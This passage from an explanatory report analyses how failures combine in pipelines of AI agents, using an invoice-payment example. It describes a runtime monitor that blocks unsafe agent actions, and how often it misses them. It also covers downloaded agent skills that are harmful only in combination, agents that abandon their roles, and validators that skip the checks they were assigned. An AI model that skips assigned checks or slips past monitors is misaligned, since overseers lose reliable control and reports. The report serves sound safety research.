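Adding one more memory then creates 440 more combinations to test, 40 pairs and 400 sets of three. Testing 9,200 combinations on 50 tasks each would take 460,000 runs. These counts leave out combinations within one type, such as two memories that are harmful together.

Testers can greatly reduce the number of runs by covering several pairs at once. A run with one memory, one set of instructions and one tool tests three pairs, so 400 well-chosen configurations can cover all 1,200 pairs. This works well if most failures need only two conditions, as NIST found for older software. But those configurations include only 400 of the 8,000 possible sets of three, so they would probably miss most failures of the kind that Zhang and colleagues found with three updates.

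A harmful combination of updates can also pass a test that never triggers the interaction between them. Both updates may be in the harness, but if the agent doesn't retrieve the relevant memory during the test, the harmful interaction may happen only months later, on a different task. One existing method re-tests the whole harness after each update. On the AgentDojo cases, it used 1,200 test runs per update and still missed 6 of the 22 failures.

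Zhang and colleagues therefore built a monitor that checks combinations of states when the agent uses them. It keeps a map of states that might affect one another. When a new state arrives, the monitor proposes possible interactions with nearby states on the map, and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, removes the implausible ones. While the agent works, the monitor records which states are involved in each decision. Once all the states in a mapped interaction are involved, a safety checker examines the agent's next action and can block it before it takes effect.

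| Benchmark | Failures with no monitor | Failures with the monitor | Share of actions checked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 22 of 157 | 2 of 157 (1.27%) | 33.6% | 32.5 seconds |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 2 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 20.1% | 28.1 seconds |
| Agent Security Bench | 19 of 1,243 | 1 of 1,243 (0.08%) | 24.6% | 19.8 seconds |

Checking every action let through only one failure across all three benchmarks, but added 80.5 to 139.5 seconds per task. The agents completed slightly more tasks with the selective monitor than with a check on every action.

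The monitor's safety checker used the benchmark's own definition of a safety violation, an advantage that a company would not have. In the invoice pipeline, somebody would first have to write down which payments count as wrong. The monitor can also miss an interaction that is not on its map. Searching three steps from each new state instead of two reduced the failures on AgentDojo from four to two. Searching four steps did not reduce failures further, but it raised the share of actions checked to 47.6%.

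The problem extends to skills that people download from public collections. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Runaway Reaction* that skills which pass security vetting individually can cause harm when an agent uses them together. They searched specifically for harmful combinations, so their results do not measure how often an ordinary user would come across one.

### Contracts between components

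Instead of testing every combination of components, engineers can write a contract for each component, stating what it assumes about its inputs and surroundings and what it guarantees in return. If the other components' guarantees satisfy each component's assumptions, and all the guarantees together imply the property the system needs, then the system has that property. Research on this approach, known as assume-guarantee reasoning, goes back at least to work by the computer scientist Cliff Jones in 1983.

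For payments in the invoice pipeline, the contracts might look like this.

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The file is a legible invoice in euros | The number it returns is the amount due, in euros |
| Checker | The number is in euros | It answers "within the limit" only if the number is 10,000 or less |
| Orchestrator | The checker's answer is about this number | It passes on the same number, and only if the checker has answered "within the limit" or a manager has approved |
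| Payment tool | The number is in euros | It sends exactly that amount, once |

If all four contracts hold, the company pays the amount on the invoice, and no payment above 10,000 euros goes out without a manager's approval. If the extractor guaranteed an amount in cents, it would conflict with the checker's assumption, and a developer could find the mistake by comparing two lines of the table. If the orchestrator treated a timeout as approval, it would break its own guarantee, so a test of the orchestrator alone could catch the error.

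Contracts are a good answer to the claim that safety cannot be built up from components. They are consistent with Spera's theorem, which concerns checks that look at one component alone, because a contract also includes assumptions about the rest of the system. The email assistant's contract could specify that it is safe only if nothing pays an account until someone has checked its new details. Adding the payment tool would then violate a written assumption. Spera objects that contract methods check a fixed combination for a property chosen in advance, whereas an agent may keep acquiring capabilities. But developers can compare contracts again whenever the agent adds a tool, and software can check some of them during a run.

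Knowing what to put in the contract is harder. Someone has to decide which outcomes the system must never produce, and know how each component behaves in both normal and unusual conditions. For the Mars Polar Lander, a useful contract would have specified that the leg sensors can give a false signal for up to about 33 milliseconds when the legs unfold, and that the software must discard it. The people who tested the sensors knew about the signal, but the written requirement didn't include it. NASA concluded that software requirements must include such hardware quirks, and that tests must cover them.

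Whoever writes a contract also has to know what the other components rely on. They would include the warning about unchecked bank details only if they realised that another component pays whatever account is on file. When different companies run the components, each would have to share information with the others that it may prefer to keep private.

Language models make contracts harder to keep. Ordinary code can guarantee that the extractor returns a number labelled in euros, by rejecting anything else, but it cannot guarantee that the model read the right number from the page. At best, the developer can report how often the model was correct in a test, for example on 995 of 1,000 invoices. Any conclusion about the whole pipeline is then only probable, and holds only for invoices like those in the test. If the agent can also rewrite its own instructions, as in Zhang and colleagues' experiments,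 an update may make a guarantee false without changing the written contract.

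## What forms do failures with several causes take?

Anyone who writes a contract or a test for a pipeline has to imagine how its components might fail together. The table lists six common forms of such failures, each with an example from the invoice pipeline and a sign an investigator could look for in the trace.

| Form | Definition | In the invoice pipeline | Sign in the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
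| Cascade | An error in one component causes errors in the components after it | The extractor reads 1,250 euros as 7,250. Every later component handles 7,250 correctly, and the bank sends it | The wrong figure first appears at one step, then at every later one |
| Joint failure | A dormant fault does harm only when a second fault or condition is present | The orchestrator treats a timeout as approval. One day the checker times out on an invoice for 40,000 euros | A rare event in a run that otherwise had the same components and settings as successful ones |
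| Mismatch of meaning | Two components take the same message to mean different things | The extractor writes the due date, 3 April, as 03/04. The payment tool reads 4 March and pays a month early | The same value on both sides of a connection, followed by an action that doesn't fit it |
| Common-cause failure | Several components fail together because they share a dependency or weakness | The company adds a second extractor to confirm amounts, but both run on the same model and both read 7,250 | Supposedly independent components give the same wrong answer or fail at the same moment |
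| Masking | One fault hides or offsets another | The extractor returns 80 euros as 8,000, and the payment tool wrongly divides by 100, so the bank sends 80 euros | A wrong value in the middle of a run that ends correctly |
| Feedback | An output returns later as an input, through memory or data | The pipeline compares each invoice with past payments. After one mistaken payment of 7,250 euros, the next one looks normal | An input that came from an earlier run and contains that run's error |

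### The forms in working systems

Language models can make a cascade hard to recognise by turning a bad input into fluent text. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes 22 incidents in a personal assistant that Wu designed and operates. In one of them, a logging bug saved a web server's error page among the material for a news digest. A model read the error messages and wrote an industry analysis about a crisis at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and the assistant sent it out as a routine digest. Anyone who looked at that step in a trace would see the cause, but nothing in the finished article would prompt them to look.

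Joint failures tend to surprise people because a dormant fault may have been there for months. Wu's incident reports therefore cover why the failure happened when it did, including any harmless conditions that coincided for the first time. They also identify a trigger that started the failure, an amplifier that spread it and a concealer that kept anyone from noticing. Nearly every incident had all three, though people will tend to list three causes if the form has a field for each.

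Even a careful comparison of messages can miss a mismatch of meaning. In the date example, the extractor's record and the payment tool's record both contain 03/04, so comparing them shows no difference. An investigator has to check the invoice or know which date format each component uses.

A message can also leave out something the next component needs. *The Decomposition Tax* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss in pipelines that solve mathematics problems in stages. The first stage reads the problem, and each later stage reads only what the previous one wrote. In the worst of its main results, a four-stage pipeline running the model Gemma 3 12B solved 15.0% of the problems. When every stage could also read the original problem, it solved 55.5%. The model and the instructions stayed the same, so the 40.5-point difference came from what the messages had left out. In a three-stage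 version, one stage had to list the quantities in the problem. Asking it to include the relationships between them reduced the loss from 36.5 points to 7.0.

A common-cause failure can occur without a shared component. Unrelated jobs in Wu's assistant contained the same copied code for suppressing error messages, so a problem in any of them could go unreported. Sixty-seven automated checks had also been running empty commands for months, so they could detect nothing.

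Feedback is hard to recognise in a single trace because a returning error looks like any other bad input. In another of Wu's incidents, old alerts stayed in the assistant's chat history, and the model later made up information from them. An investigator can trace such an error only if the system recorded which earlier run produced each item in memory.

### How the forms overlap

One failure can take several of these forms. The cents error begins as a mismatch of meaning, and the wrong amount then cascades. When two extractors misread the same invoice, their errors share a common cause, and those errors become feedback if the pipeline uses the resulting payment to judge later invoices.

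This happens because the forms describe different aspects of a failure. Mismatches and common causes describe where a failure starts, cascades and feedback describe how it spreads, and joint failure and masking describe which combinations of faults do harm. When there are two faults, joint failure and masking are opposites.

| Faults present | Result in a joint failure | Result when faults offset each other |
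|---|---|---|
| Neither | Correct | Correct |
| A alone | Correct | Wrong |
| B alone | Correct | Wrong |
| A and B | Wrong | Correct |

A pipeline with two offsetting faults passes every test of its final output, and it goes wrong only when somebody repairs one of them.

### How one fault hides another

In the simplest kind of masking, an early fault stops the run before it reaches a later one. *LoopVSR* (2026), which describes a tool for repairing lip-reading software, includes three test cases with two planted faults each. The later fault affected steps such as choosing which video frames to use, but it could not be observed because the early fault made all 20 test samples fail. After the tool repaired the early fault, the software ran again but still contained the later one, so the tool reran the whole pipeline after every repair instead of stopping when the crashes stopped.

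This kind of masking wastes time, but everyone knows the system is broken. Offsetting faults are more dangerous because the system appears to work. They can build up through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose the extractor has returned cents from the start. The developer who connected the bank saw that amounts were 100 times too large and made the payment tool divide by 100. Someone else noticed that managers had to approve invoices for 200 euros and raised the checker's limit from 10,000 to 1,000,000. The pipeline now pays the right amounts and asks for approval at the right times.

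Then a new developer finds that the extractor returns cents and fixes it. The table follows a 40,000-euro invoice, which needs a manager's approval.

| Components repaired | Amount reaching the checker | Checker's limit | Manager asked? | Bank sends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Yes | 40,000 euros |
| Extractor | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | No | 400 euros |
| Extractor and payment tool | 40,000 | 1,000,000 | No | 40,000 euros |
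| All three | 40,000 | 10,000 | Yes | 40,000 euros |

Repairing only the extractor makes the company underpay, and the supplier will soon complain. After two repairs, the payment is correct again and the developer may think the job is finished, but nobody is approving large invoices any more. This partly repaired pipeline is less safe than the one with all three faults, yet its final messages look just as good.

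The original pipeline's trace contained a warning, an amount of 4,000,000 for an invoice of 40,000. Checking the final payment would have missed it, but checking each step against its contract would have found all three faults while the pipeline was still working. Another sign of masking is that a system gets worse right after a correct repair.

### Better components, worse systems

Researchers measured this effect well before companies built pipelines from large language models. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) studied a system that wrote captions for photographs. A detector listed words for what it detected in the picture. A language model, which had no access to the picture, turned the words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then picked the caption that best matched the picture.

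In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. When people corrected the list, the caption became worse, because the language model assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses and described a person instead. Nushi and colleagues called this "non-monotonic error", meaning that better output from one component can produce worse output from the system. They suggested that it can happen when developers have tuned one component to suppress the mistakes of an earlier one.

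To find out which components were worth improving, they paid online workers to correct each component's output for 1,000 images. They then ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and other workers judged the captions.

| Output that people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Activities listed by the detector | 57.1% |
| Objects listed by the detector | 69.1% |
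| Everything listed by the detector | 68.0% |
| Language model's captions | 59.3% |
| Reranker's choice | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

Correcting the activities made the system slightly worse, both alone and on top of the object corrections. The differences are small (0.7 points is seven images in 1,000) and could be due to chance. Another plausible explanation is that the language model sometimes couldn't build a sensible sentence around the right verb, as in "A woman holding an office". The designers had expected improving the detector to help most, but improving the reranker helped more.

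One natural response is to retrain the later components, so that they learn to use the better input. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail* (a different Wu), showed that this doesn't always work. They call a change a "self-defeating improvement" if it makes one model better by its own test but makes a later model worse, even after retraining. In symbols, let v be the earlier model, w the later one and ℓ the error each makes on its own test. Replacing v with v′ and retraining w as w′ is self-defeating if

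ℓ(v′) ≤ ℓ(v) but ℓ(w′) > ℓ(w).

They split the later model's error, beyond what even an ideal system would make, into three parts.

- Upstream error comes from information that the earlier model's output lacks, so no later model could recover it.
- Approximation error arises when the later model is too simple to make the best use of that output. A model that can only separate two groups with a straight line is no help if the boundary between them is now curved.
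- Estimation error arises when the later model could make good use of the output, but has too little training data to learn how.

Improving the earlier model can increase any of these. When a later model depends on two earlier ones, the upstream error also depends on how much their mistakes cancel out. Suppose a car is 50 metres away. One model estimates 54 metres, another estimates 46, and a third component averages them to get 50. If an engineer corrects the first model, the average falls to 48. Retraining would help here, because the third component could learn to rely on the corrected model and ignore the other.

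Wu and colleagues experimented on a system of the kind found in self-driving cars. One model estimated depth from a pair of camera images, and other models used the result to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with a more accurate one, lowering the average error from 1.28 to 1.21. After retraining, the car detector's score fell from 39.91 to 38.75 out of 100. The score of a second type of car detector also fell, from 33.64 to 32.78.

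The likely reason is that the new depth model was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate further away, where most of the cars were. The depth model's test gave a lot of weight to nearby points, while the car detector depended on accurate depths for distant ones. No fault was hiding another here, but a developer who looked only at the depth model's score would have approved the change.

For pedestrians, the effect was larger with one detector, whose score fell from 34.42 to 27.64. This was odd, because the test covered only pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new depth model was better. But the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose outlines had become noisier. When trained only on nearby pedestrians, it scored 34.20 with the new depth model and 30.53 with the old one. The 34.20 was only about equal to its original score, although the second detector's score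 rose from 43.02 to 46.14.

Both studies suggest that the risk comes mainly from partial improvements. With perfect depth data, the first car detector scored 68.06, far higher than with either model. The caption system did best when people had corrected all three components. But real engineering projects usually consist of partial improvements made by different teams at different times.

Even so, Wu and colleagues say that improving a component often helps later models too. *Optimizing Model Selection for Compound AI Systems* goes further and assumes that a system's performance rises whenever any component's does. This assumption makes it much easier to search for a good combination of models, but it fails for a pipeline like the one with the three offsetting faults.

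### Repairs to pipelines of language models

More recent experiments have found similar problems in pipelines built entirely from language models. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested a customer-service agent for an online shop. Its four modules rewrote the customer's request, planned the steps, chose a tool, and wrote the reply. To find out which module caused the most trouble, they replaced each one's output with a stronger model's and reran the later modules. The router, which chooses the tool, caused the most trouble.

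The obvious repair was to add five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt. A second repair added five such examples to the module that rewrites the request. The table shows how each repair changed the agent's average failure score, where a positive number means the agent got worse. For scale, the score averaged 1.87 when the agent's first action was right and 4.69 when it was wrong.

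| Model running the agent | Examples added to the router | Examples added to the request rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +0.243 | −0.191 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.683 | −0.659 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.013 | −0.402 |

The router repair harmed two of the three agents and made almost no difference to the third. The gains from the other repair were not statistically significant by themselves, but the difference between the two repairs was significant for the two agents that the router repair harmed.

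Yoon and Kim suggest that the later modules had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, so that changing those mistakes disrupted them. This fits their measure of adaptation, which was 98.2% and 96.0% for the two agents that got worse and 0% for the one that didn't. But three agents are too few to establish a pattern, and it is not obvious how an off-the-shelf model would have adapted to another module's mistakes. A simpler possibility for Qwen3-32B is that its examples, which corrected mistakes GPT-4o mini had made, were just unhelpful.

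The harm was also specific to this kind of repair. Rewriting the router's instructions or giving it a stronger model had almost no effect. Replacing the router's choice with the correct one cut the failure score by 2.007 for GPT-4o mini and 1.795 for Llama 4 Scout. As with the depth model, a complete correction helped far more than a partial one. The experiment covered one pipeline and only the agent's first action, so results might differ in longer conversations.

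The location of a repair also mattered in the mathematics pipelines. Bu and colleagues took pipelines in which one message lost information, and let a single stage read the original problem again. Choosing the stage after the loss worked better than choosing the stage before it, for all seven models on both sets of problems, even though everything later depends on the earlier stage. Choosing the stage before the loss made all seven models do worse than no repair on one set, by between 0.5 and 7 points, and harmed three of the seven on the other. With Gemma 3 12B, choosing the stage after the loss recovered 23.5 of the 25 points that could be gained by showing the problem to every stage.

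Companies may face the same risk without changing anything themselves, because a provider can update its model. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites research in which updated models did better on average but failed on individual cases that the older version had handled. If the rest of a pipeline contains workarounds for the old version's behavior, a better average is weak evidence that the whole pipeline will still work.

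### What MAST counts

Several later studies build on the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from systems in which several AI agents work together, often by playing roles such as programmer and tester. Six experts read 150 traces from five such systems, each spending more than 20 hours. They began without a fixed list of failure types and added types as they found them, until further reading revealed no new ones.

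To test whether the definitions were clear, three experts labelled 15 traces in three rounds, discussing their disagreements and revising the definitions as they went. In the final rounds their agreement was κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. A model then labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. The final list has 14 types of failure, or "modes", in three categories.

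| Category | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising when to stop (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing conversation history (2.8%), disobeying a role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents | 32% | Actions that don't match the agent's reasoning (13.2%), drifting from the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
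| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification (9.1%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

The 14 percentages add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the failures found, not of all the traces. *Maat* (2026) notes that the figures have changed between versions of the MAST paper, so other accounts may give different ones.

MAST describes what an agent visibly did wrong, while the six forms describe how causes combine, so the two don't match one to one. Incorrect verification, for example, is often half of a joint failure, and the other half is the mistake the verifier should have caught. Withholding information or failing to ask for clarification can lead to a mismatch of meaning. MAST has no mode for common-cause failure, masking or feedback between runs. Someone who reads one trace at a time would struggle to see that two agents share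 a weakness, or that an input came from a mistake made last month.

Several modes can also occur in a single agent, such as repeating a step or stopping too early. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapted MAST to single agents that operate a computer, and kept or reinterpreted most of the modes. Some modes depend on the system's design. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), three modes, including step repetition, do not arise when each agent keeps its own record of the conversation.

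Even the category for misalignment between agents includes many failures in which no agent misunderstood another. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for traces in which an agent had misjudged what another agent knew or intended. Of 423 traces with a label from this category, they set aside 258 because the other "agent" was a program that only ran code. They had checked eight of the 258 individually, and all eight fitted. In a second pass over 242 traces from other systems, only 39 clearly showed such a misjudgment. The category's 32% therefore can't be used to estimate how common interaction faults are.

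A broader collection of failures doesn't provide that estimate either. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, gathered 1,196 failures from GitHub, where programmers share code and report bugs. By their comparison, 63% were of types that MAST does not include. Failures in outside tools and services were the largest group, at 26.3%, but made up only 2.8% of the failures they had collected from research papers.

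Li and colleagues put only ten of the 1,196 failures in a "mixed" category, in which the agent and something outside it both contributed. This low count does not show that combined failures are rare, because the method made them hard to find. A model first split every report into steps with a single fault each, and the researchers then classified those steps. Of the 467 reports they used, 301 contained more than one failure, but the final counts do not show whether the failures in a report combined to cause harm or were unrelated.

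### How far to trust the MAST results

Cemri and colleagues argue that many failures come from a system's design rather than from the model. They tested this on ChatDev, which imitates a software company with agents as executives, programmers and testers. The agent playing the chief product officer sometimes ended a discussion before the chief executive had agreed. The researchers changed the instructions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion, and told the agents that check the work to focus on unusual cases. The success rate rose from 25.0% to 34.4% with the same model.

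The reported 9.4% increase is actually 9.4 percentage points, or three more successes on 32 tasks (11 instead of 8). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size. A larger change, which sent work back for revision until the chief technology officer approved it, raised the total to 13. On a standard set of coding problems, where ChatDev already succeeded 89.6% of the time, the new instructions added 0.7 points and the larger change added 1.9. These results are consistent with the argument about design but support it only weakly.

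Most of the traces come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now far behind the best available. Newer models may repeat fewer steps or better recognise when to stop. The other failure modes would then make up a larger share of failures, even if they had not become more common.

A model assigned most of the labels, which is another source of error. It agreed with human experts less (κ = 0.77) than they agreed with one another. It found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and about one in six of its labels was wrong by their judgement. The labels are good enough for a rough picture, but rare modes such as withholding information, at 0.85%, could be badly miscounted.

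Cemri and colleagues also define failure as not achieving the task's objective. By that definition, an invoice pipeline that pays the right amount without the required check has succeeded. Their data show that successful runs can contain serious mistakes. In ChatDev, the labelling model found incorrect verification in 20% of successful runs and 25% of failed ones.

### Correct answers from agents that don't cooperate

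*Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (So, Jang and Kim, 2026) studied teams of agents designed by an automatic training method, which uses example questions to choose each agent's role and which agents read one another's messages. Each team was trained on one subject, such as law or mathematics, and tested on others. All the agents ran on GPT-oss-20B.

A team of agents trained on legal questions answered 41.8% of university science questions correctly, slightly more than the 38.9% for a team trained on science. The records of teams working outside their subject show that many agents were not doing their jobs, which the scores alone don't show. In one case, an agent meant to extract legal text attempted a physics calculation. In another, a validator solved the problem again instead of checking the answer it was given. So and colleagues use the term "illusory coordination" for cases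 like these, where the team gives good answers because the model is strong enough to answer alone.

They measured it in two ways. The first measure, role alignment, compares the texts that agents write. For each agent it is

R = S₁ × (1 − S₂),

where S₁ is the similarity between the agent's output and its role description, and S₂ is the average similarity between its output and the other agents' outputs. An agent scores well if it sticks to its role and contributes something different from the others. When the legal team answered science questions, its role alignment fell to 22% of its value on legal questions.

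The second measure estimates how much each agent's output draws on the messages it received, counting a message as negative if a judge model finds it unhelpful. The total was below zero for the legal team on science questions.

Accuracy barely correlated with either measure. Across the six subjects, the correlation ranged from −0.096 to 0.113 for role alignment and from −0.081 to 0.123 for the use of messages. A team trained on detective puzzles failed in the opposite way, keeping 82% of its role alignment on common-sense questions but answering only 19.5% of them correctly.

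Text similarity is a crude measure of whether an agent is doing its job. An agent that checks a calculation perfectly may write mostly numbers, which look nothing like its role description. In a separate test, giving agents roles from the wrong subject cut accuracy by 8.6 to 18.6 points, so roles mattered more than the near-zero correlations suggest. Using connections from the wrong subject had a much smaller effect, ranging from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 2.8, which supports the idea that the agents often gained little from one another's messages.

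A judge model also used the MAST modes to sort the failures in 100 records from teams working outside their subject. It put 59.1% of the failures in six modes concerned with roles or the flow of information, although one of those modes, step repetition, doesn't require a second agent.

Whether the validator checks the first answer or works out its own may not matter for a quiz question, as long as the final answer is right, but it matters a great deal in the invoice pipeline. Suppose the checker ignored the extractor's number and read the invoice itself. Whenever the extractor was correct, the checker's verdict would be too, and nobody would notice the difference. But if the extractor turned 1,250 euros into 12,500, the checker would see 1,250 on the invoice and answer "within the limit", and the payment tool would send 12,500 euros.

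## How do errors grow, shrink or coincide between components?

The simplest way to estimate a pipeline's reliability is to multiply the reliabilities of its steps. If each step is right 98% of the time, a run of n steps is right with probability 0.98ⁿ. If a check after each step repairs 70% of the errors, the error rate per step falls from 2% to 0.6%, and the probability becomes 0.994ⁿ.

| Steps | Correct runs without checks | Correct runs with checks |
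|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90.4% | 97.0% |
| 20 | 66.8% | 88.7% |
| 100 | 13.3% | 54.8% |

This arithmetic assumes that errors at different steps are independent, every step has to be right, and no later step can correct a mistake. Real pipelines break all three assumptions, which makes them sometimes more reliable than the arithmetic predicts and sometimes less.

Steps often fail on the same runs. If 2% of invoices are badly scanned and all 20 steps fail on exactly those, 98% of runs are correct. If no two steps fail on the same invoice, the failures add up to 40% and 60% of runs are correct. The 66.8% estimate, which assumes independent errors, is near the bottom of this range, so multiplying the steps' accuracies can make a pipeline look worse than it is. It can also make a pipeline look far better than it is, because the 98% accuracy figure usually comes from testing each step alone. The cents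 error would make every payment wrong even if each component scored 100% on its own test.

A pipeline can pay a supplier the correct amount even if some steps produce errors, such as when the reporting model misspells the supplier's name. But an unnecessary step can make the payment wrong, for example by rounding 1,249.60 euros to 1,250.

Later events can also correct an error, as when an underpaid supplier complains and someone fixes the payment. But a later step can spoil a correct result too. This matters a lot for checks, because at 98% reliability there are 49 correct outputs for every wrong one. If the check in the table also spoiled 1% of correct outputs, a 20-step pipeline would get 72.7% of runs right instead of 88.7%. If it spoiled about 1.4%, it would introduce as many errors as it corrected.

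### Checks that fail together

Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of wrong invoices. If their misses are independent, both miss the same one 10% × 10% = 1% of the time. Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a smudged scan or a model that both use. The shared cause defeats both checkers on 3% of wrong invoices, and each misses another 7% for reasons of its own:

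0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%.

Out of 1,000 wrong invoices, 35 now get past both checkers instead of 10. Adding a third checker with the same weakness reduces this only to about 30, and adding more like it would not bring the number any lower. If the shared cause affected half as many invoices, and each checker still missed 10% in total, about 22 would get past just two checkers.

It also matters whether two components make the same mistake or different ones. If two extractors misread an invoice and ordinary code compares their answers, the code will raise an alarm when they return 7,250 and 1,260, but not when they return the same wrong number.

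### How often models make the same mistakes

Language models often choose the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Some of this agreement is chance, since a multiple-choice question has few wrong options, but the shared errors still hurt voting. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Giving weak models an equal vote may explain part of the gap.

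All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions, or about one in 62. If their errors had been independent, all 15 would have missed only about one question in 33,000, even if each model had been wrong half the time.

Choosing better models may not make their errors more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between models that shared a developer or base architecture, and between more accurate models. A company that pairs the two best models will probably see fewer errors overall, but a larger share of the remaining errors could be identical.

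Some errors that models appear to share are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 older models' answers to more than 12,000 questions, and all 37 got the same 160 wrong. Each of those 160 questions had nine wrong options, so if the models had chosen among them at random, about 23% would have picked the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same option, and on six others, 36 did. In some cases the models agreed because the question was flawed.

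These are tests of knowledge, and reading an amount from an invoice is a different task. It has many more possible wrong answers, so identical mistakes should be rarer. But a smudged 1 that looks like a 7 could mislead every model in the same way.

### What the 17-fold figure measures

Independent AI agents are often said to amplify errors 17-fold, and a central coordinator to limit this to about four-fold. These figures come from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google researchers. The study compared single agents with four kinds of team, usually with three working agents each. In independent teams, the agents didn't communicate and the system combined their results at the end. Centralised teams had an orchestrator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined the two.

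The main models were three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 and two smaller versions), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash to 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 4.5). All nine are now well behind the best models. The tasks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, crafting objects in Minecraft, repairing software and using the command line.

The study reports "error amplification" of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralised, 5.1 for hybrid and 4.4 for centralised. Google's summary for general readers, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026), describes this as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. A reader could easily conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent.

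Single agents failed on 53.4% of tasks, so a team's failure rate could be at most 1.87 times as high, even if it failed every task. Independent teams failed on 63.0% of tasks, or 1.18 times the single-agent rate, and centralised teams failed on 53.7%, or 1.01 times that rate.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a more general limit. If each of n agents errs independently with probability p, and any error spoils the result, the team fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most np. A team of three therefore fails at most three times as often as one agent.

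An early version of the study defined error amplification as the team's failure rate divided by the single agent's. The current version calls the 17.2 a "trace-level" factor and keeps the ratio of failure rates as a separate measure. Kim and colleagues estimate this factor from the tokens (small units of text) in the records of runs, and intend it to show how coordination failures compound as agents work. It is closer to measuring extra work within a run than wrong results. Each kind of team has a single value for all six sets of tasks, so the 17.2 can't show how errors spread on any particular task.

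The early version, with 180 combinations of model, team and task set, also found that amplification did more damage when agents had more tools (p = 0.007). In the current version, with 260 combinations, the estimate has the opposite sign and is not statistically significant (p = 0.332).

The study's measurements of factual errors are more useful. If E₁ is a single agent's error rate and E₂ is the team's, the share of errors that the team removes is

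(E₁ − E₂) / E₁.

Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work removed 22.7% of factual errors on average, and 31.4% in financial analysis. Independent teams made 4.6% more errors than a single agent. Checking therefore helped, as the popular account suggests, but much less than one would expect from comparing 17.2 with 4.4.

Fewer factual errors did not always mean more completed tasks. The table shows success rates for the four sets of tasks in the original study.

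| Tasks | Single agent | Centralised team | Decentralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Crafting in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

Agents doing financial analysis could research different parts of a question at the same time, but in Minecraft each action changed what the next one could use. A single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting it. A centralised team had one agent look up the recipe, a second check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third craft the wall. Independent teams did worst on the Minecraft tasks, succeeding 17.0% of the time.

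Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same total budget, so messages between agents used up tokens that could have gone to the task. The equal budget makes the comparison fair on cost, but a company willing to pay more might get better results from a team. The ranking can also change with the model. In a later test on web research, independent teams did worse than a single agent when both used GPT-5.2, but better when both used Gemini 3 Pro or Gemini 3 Flash.

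### Confidence without evidence

An error can also grow when a later component treats a guess as a finding. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) describes a May 2026 experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 forecast the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. The experiment compared five arrangements of the model, all with the same tools and no web search. In the sequential pipeline, a researcher passed notes to an analyst, which passed an analysis to a forecaster.

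One question was whether the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, would win a game by at least eight points. The other four arrangements had no useful evidence and answered 50%. The pipeline answered 25%, and the Bills won by that margin. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, the later stages never checked whether the earlier ones had found any real evidence, and the forecaster committed to a number because its input looked like analysis.

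This is one question out of 100, and the researchers picked it as a case study because the five arrangements disagreed so much about it. They had predicted this kind of failure, which makes the example more convincing, but one example doesn't show how often the failure happens. They also write that the pipeline did worst on geopolitics, as overconfidence might suggest, although their table ranks it third of five on that topic.

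The pipeline did best overall. The table gives each arrangement's Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time would score 0.25.

| Arrangement | Brier score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential pipeline | 0.153 | $0.36 |
| Independent forecasts, then combined | 0.159 | $0.10 |
| Orchestrator with specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 |
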